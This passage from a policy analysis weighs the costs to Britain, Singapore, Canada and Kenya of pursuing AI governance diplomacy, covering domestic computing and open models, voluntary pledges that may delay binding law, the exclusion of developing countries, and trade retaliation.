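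Domestic computing protects a country's access to AI only if the country also has a model to run. A data centre in Manchester or Toronto that depends on an American company's servers or licence could still lose the service, as foreign users did in June 2026. An open-weight model on local machines would keep working, though it might be less capable and have weaker safeguards. For a government that mainly fears losing access, the cheapest sensible option is probably modest computing, a tested open model, and staff who can maintain both. That would leave money for safety work, which a national frontier programme probably would not.

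### False reassurance

Weak promises can do harm if they make stronger rules seem unnecessary. A company that has signed a pledge can cite it when critics complain, as Google DeepMind did when British lawmakers criticized it in 2025. Ministers can justify postponing a law by pointing to the same pledge as evidence that they have acted.

Whether a voluntary pledge does more good than harm depends on how much it delays a binding law. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a law would reduce a risk by 40% and has an even chance of passing, so the expected reduction is 20%. A pledge reduces the risk by 5% if no law passes. If the pledge lowers the law's chances to 40%, the expected reduction falls to 19% (0.4 × 40 + 0.6 × 5). If it lowers them only to 45%, the expected reduction rises to almost 21%. In this example, the pledge does net harm if it lowers the law's chances by more than about seven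 percentage points.

A temporary voluntary code can stay in place when the law meant to replace it fails, as happened in Canada. In September 2023 the government introduced a voluntary code for developers of generative AI, to apply until parliament passed a proposed AI law. The bill died in January 2025 when parliament was suspended, but the code remained. The code probably did not cause the bill's failure, since the bill had many critics and the suspension followed Justin Trudeau's decision to resign.

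Britain offers more direct evidence of delay. It chose to seek the Manchester Compact before passing an AI law, although Business Quarter reports that parliament was pressing for stronger domestic oversight. If the compact arrives late or contains little, Britain will have lost at least a year. But its officials may prefer to wait for reasons unrelated to any pledge, such as fear of deterring investors or annoying Washington.

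Laws in Europe and California followed the Seoul commitments, which is evidence against the view that voluntary pledges replace regulation. The evidence that pledges increase public trust in companies is even weaker, since it consists mainly of companies and ministers citing the pledges.

Testing bodies can also reassure people without giving them evidence. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) describes an American testing centre that has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. Officials recently asked its staff to report informally to the White House. Critics fear the government could soften the centre's findings to suit the industry, while others hope the move will bring the centre more money and influence. A middle power that relies on the centre's approval of a model would have no published evidence to examine.

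Governments can protect themselves by giving every pledge an end date and saying what law will follow if companies break it. They can also publish the names of companies that miss a deadline.

### Exclusion

Rules written by a few wealthy countries can turn a temporary lead into a permanent one. The Non-Proliferation Treaty did this openly by limiting nuclear-power status to countries that had tested a weapon before 1967. India refused to join, arguing that the treaty divided the world unfairly. An AI agreement could have a similar effect if it let existing developers keep models above a capability threshold but barred newcomers from building them. It could also reserve the best defensive tools for trusted allies, as Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos did in practice.

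For its 2024 report *Governing AI for Humanity*, a UN advisory body examined seven AI governance initiatives outside the UN. Only seven countries, all members of the G7, belonged to every initiative, while 118 countries, mostly in the developing world, belonged to none. According to Chatham House, countries without advanced chips and models are also less able to shape technical standards, so taking part in meetings does not give them equal influence.

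Governments in developing countries have raised the issue in different ways. Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, has focused mostly on who makes the decisions. He told the UN General Assembly in September 2024 that AI was creating an "oligopoly of knowledge" and called for governance in which every state had a seat. African governments focused mostly on who has the resources when they proposed a $60 billion fund for AI on the continent at a summit in Kigali in April 2025, to pay for such things as computing and skills. India made both arguments at the Paris and New Delhi summits.

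In July 2026 Xi Jinping promised cooperation with Africa, Latin America and Southeast Asia through a new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, according to Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026). Countries that feel unwelcome in Western-led groups may adopt standards from the Chinese organization instead, which would make it harder to agree on a common approach to dangerous models.

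The objection that rules exclude countries is weaker when the rules affect only the most powerful models. A Kenyan clinic loses little, and may gain some protection, if an American company must test its next model for weapons risks. The objection is stronger when the rules restrict chips, open models or access to security tools.

Sponsors can make the limits more attractive by offering benefits with them. They could share test results, pay for testing in African and Asian languages, and give poorer governments early access to defensive tools. Naming a budget for this help would make the September call's promises on access more credible.

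### How the costs differ

| Cost | Britain | Singapore | Canada | Kenya |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retaliation | Extra 10% tariff; dispute over digital tax | Extra 12.5% tariff; 20% proposed | Extra 10% tariff; dropped digital tax in 2025 | Outside both 2026 rounds of Section 301 tariffs |
| Strained alliances | Needs American models and coalition support | Needs good relations with Washington and Beijing | Signed both calls while relying on the American market | Could face a choice between Western and Chinese groups |
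| Needs at home | Cyber defence competes with diplomacy for experts | Few specialists to spread across many tasks | Small testing institute and an AI industry to support | Electricity, computing and skills are more urgent |
| False reassurance | Domestic law waits for a G20 agreement | Relies heavily on voluntary frameworks | Voluntary code outlived the bill it was meant to precede | Has guidance and proposals but little binding AI law |
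| Exclusion | Can exclude others through texts it sponsors | Can speak for small states but is itself rich | Can exclude others through G7 agreements | Can lose access and influence |

Retaliation is the most serious risk for Canada, which sent about three-quarters of its goods exports to the United States in 2024 and has already given way once. Canada has still taken a more open position than Britain on AI. The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain* (2026), which reproduces the two countries' joint statement, records that Canada's AI minister gathered like-minded ministers three days before the September call. Canada may have judged that a non-binding declaration would annoy Washington much less than a tax. RUSI's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race* recommends that Canada also work with Britain on putting AI to use, which would make diplomacy easier to defend to Canadian voters.

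Singapore's trade is worth about three times its economic output, so a tariff war would hurt it even more. It can reduce this risk by focusing on testing methods and technical standards, which both leading AI states tolerate more readily than limits. Britain has more diplomatic influence but faces the hardest choice between partners, because the institute that makes it useful to other middle powers depends on American permission.

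Kenya risks little American retaliation by comparison, though the United States could still use aid or trade preferences to pressure it. Its main risks are being excluded and having scarce staff diverted to diplomacy. The few specialists it sends to meetings in London, Geneva and New York might be the same people who could protect the mobile payment systems that millions of Kenyans use every day. Wealthier sponsors could reduce the strain on staff by paying for Kenyan experts to take part and for others to do their work at home.
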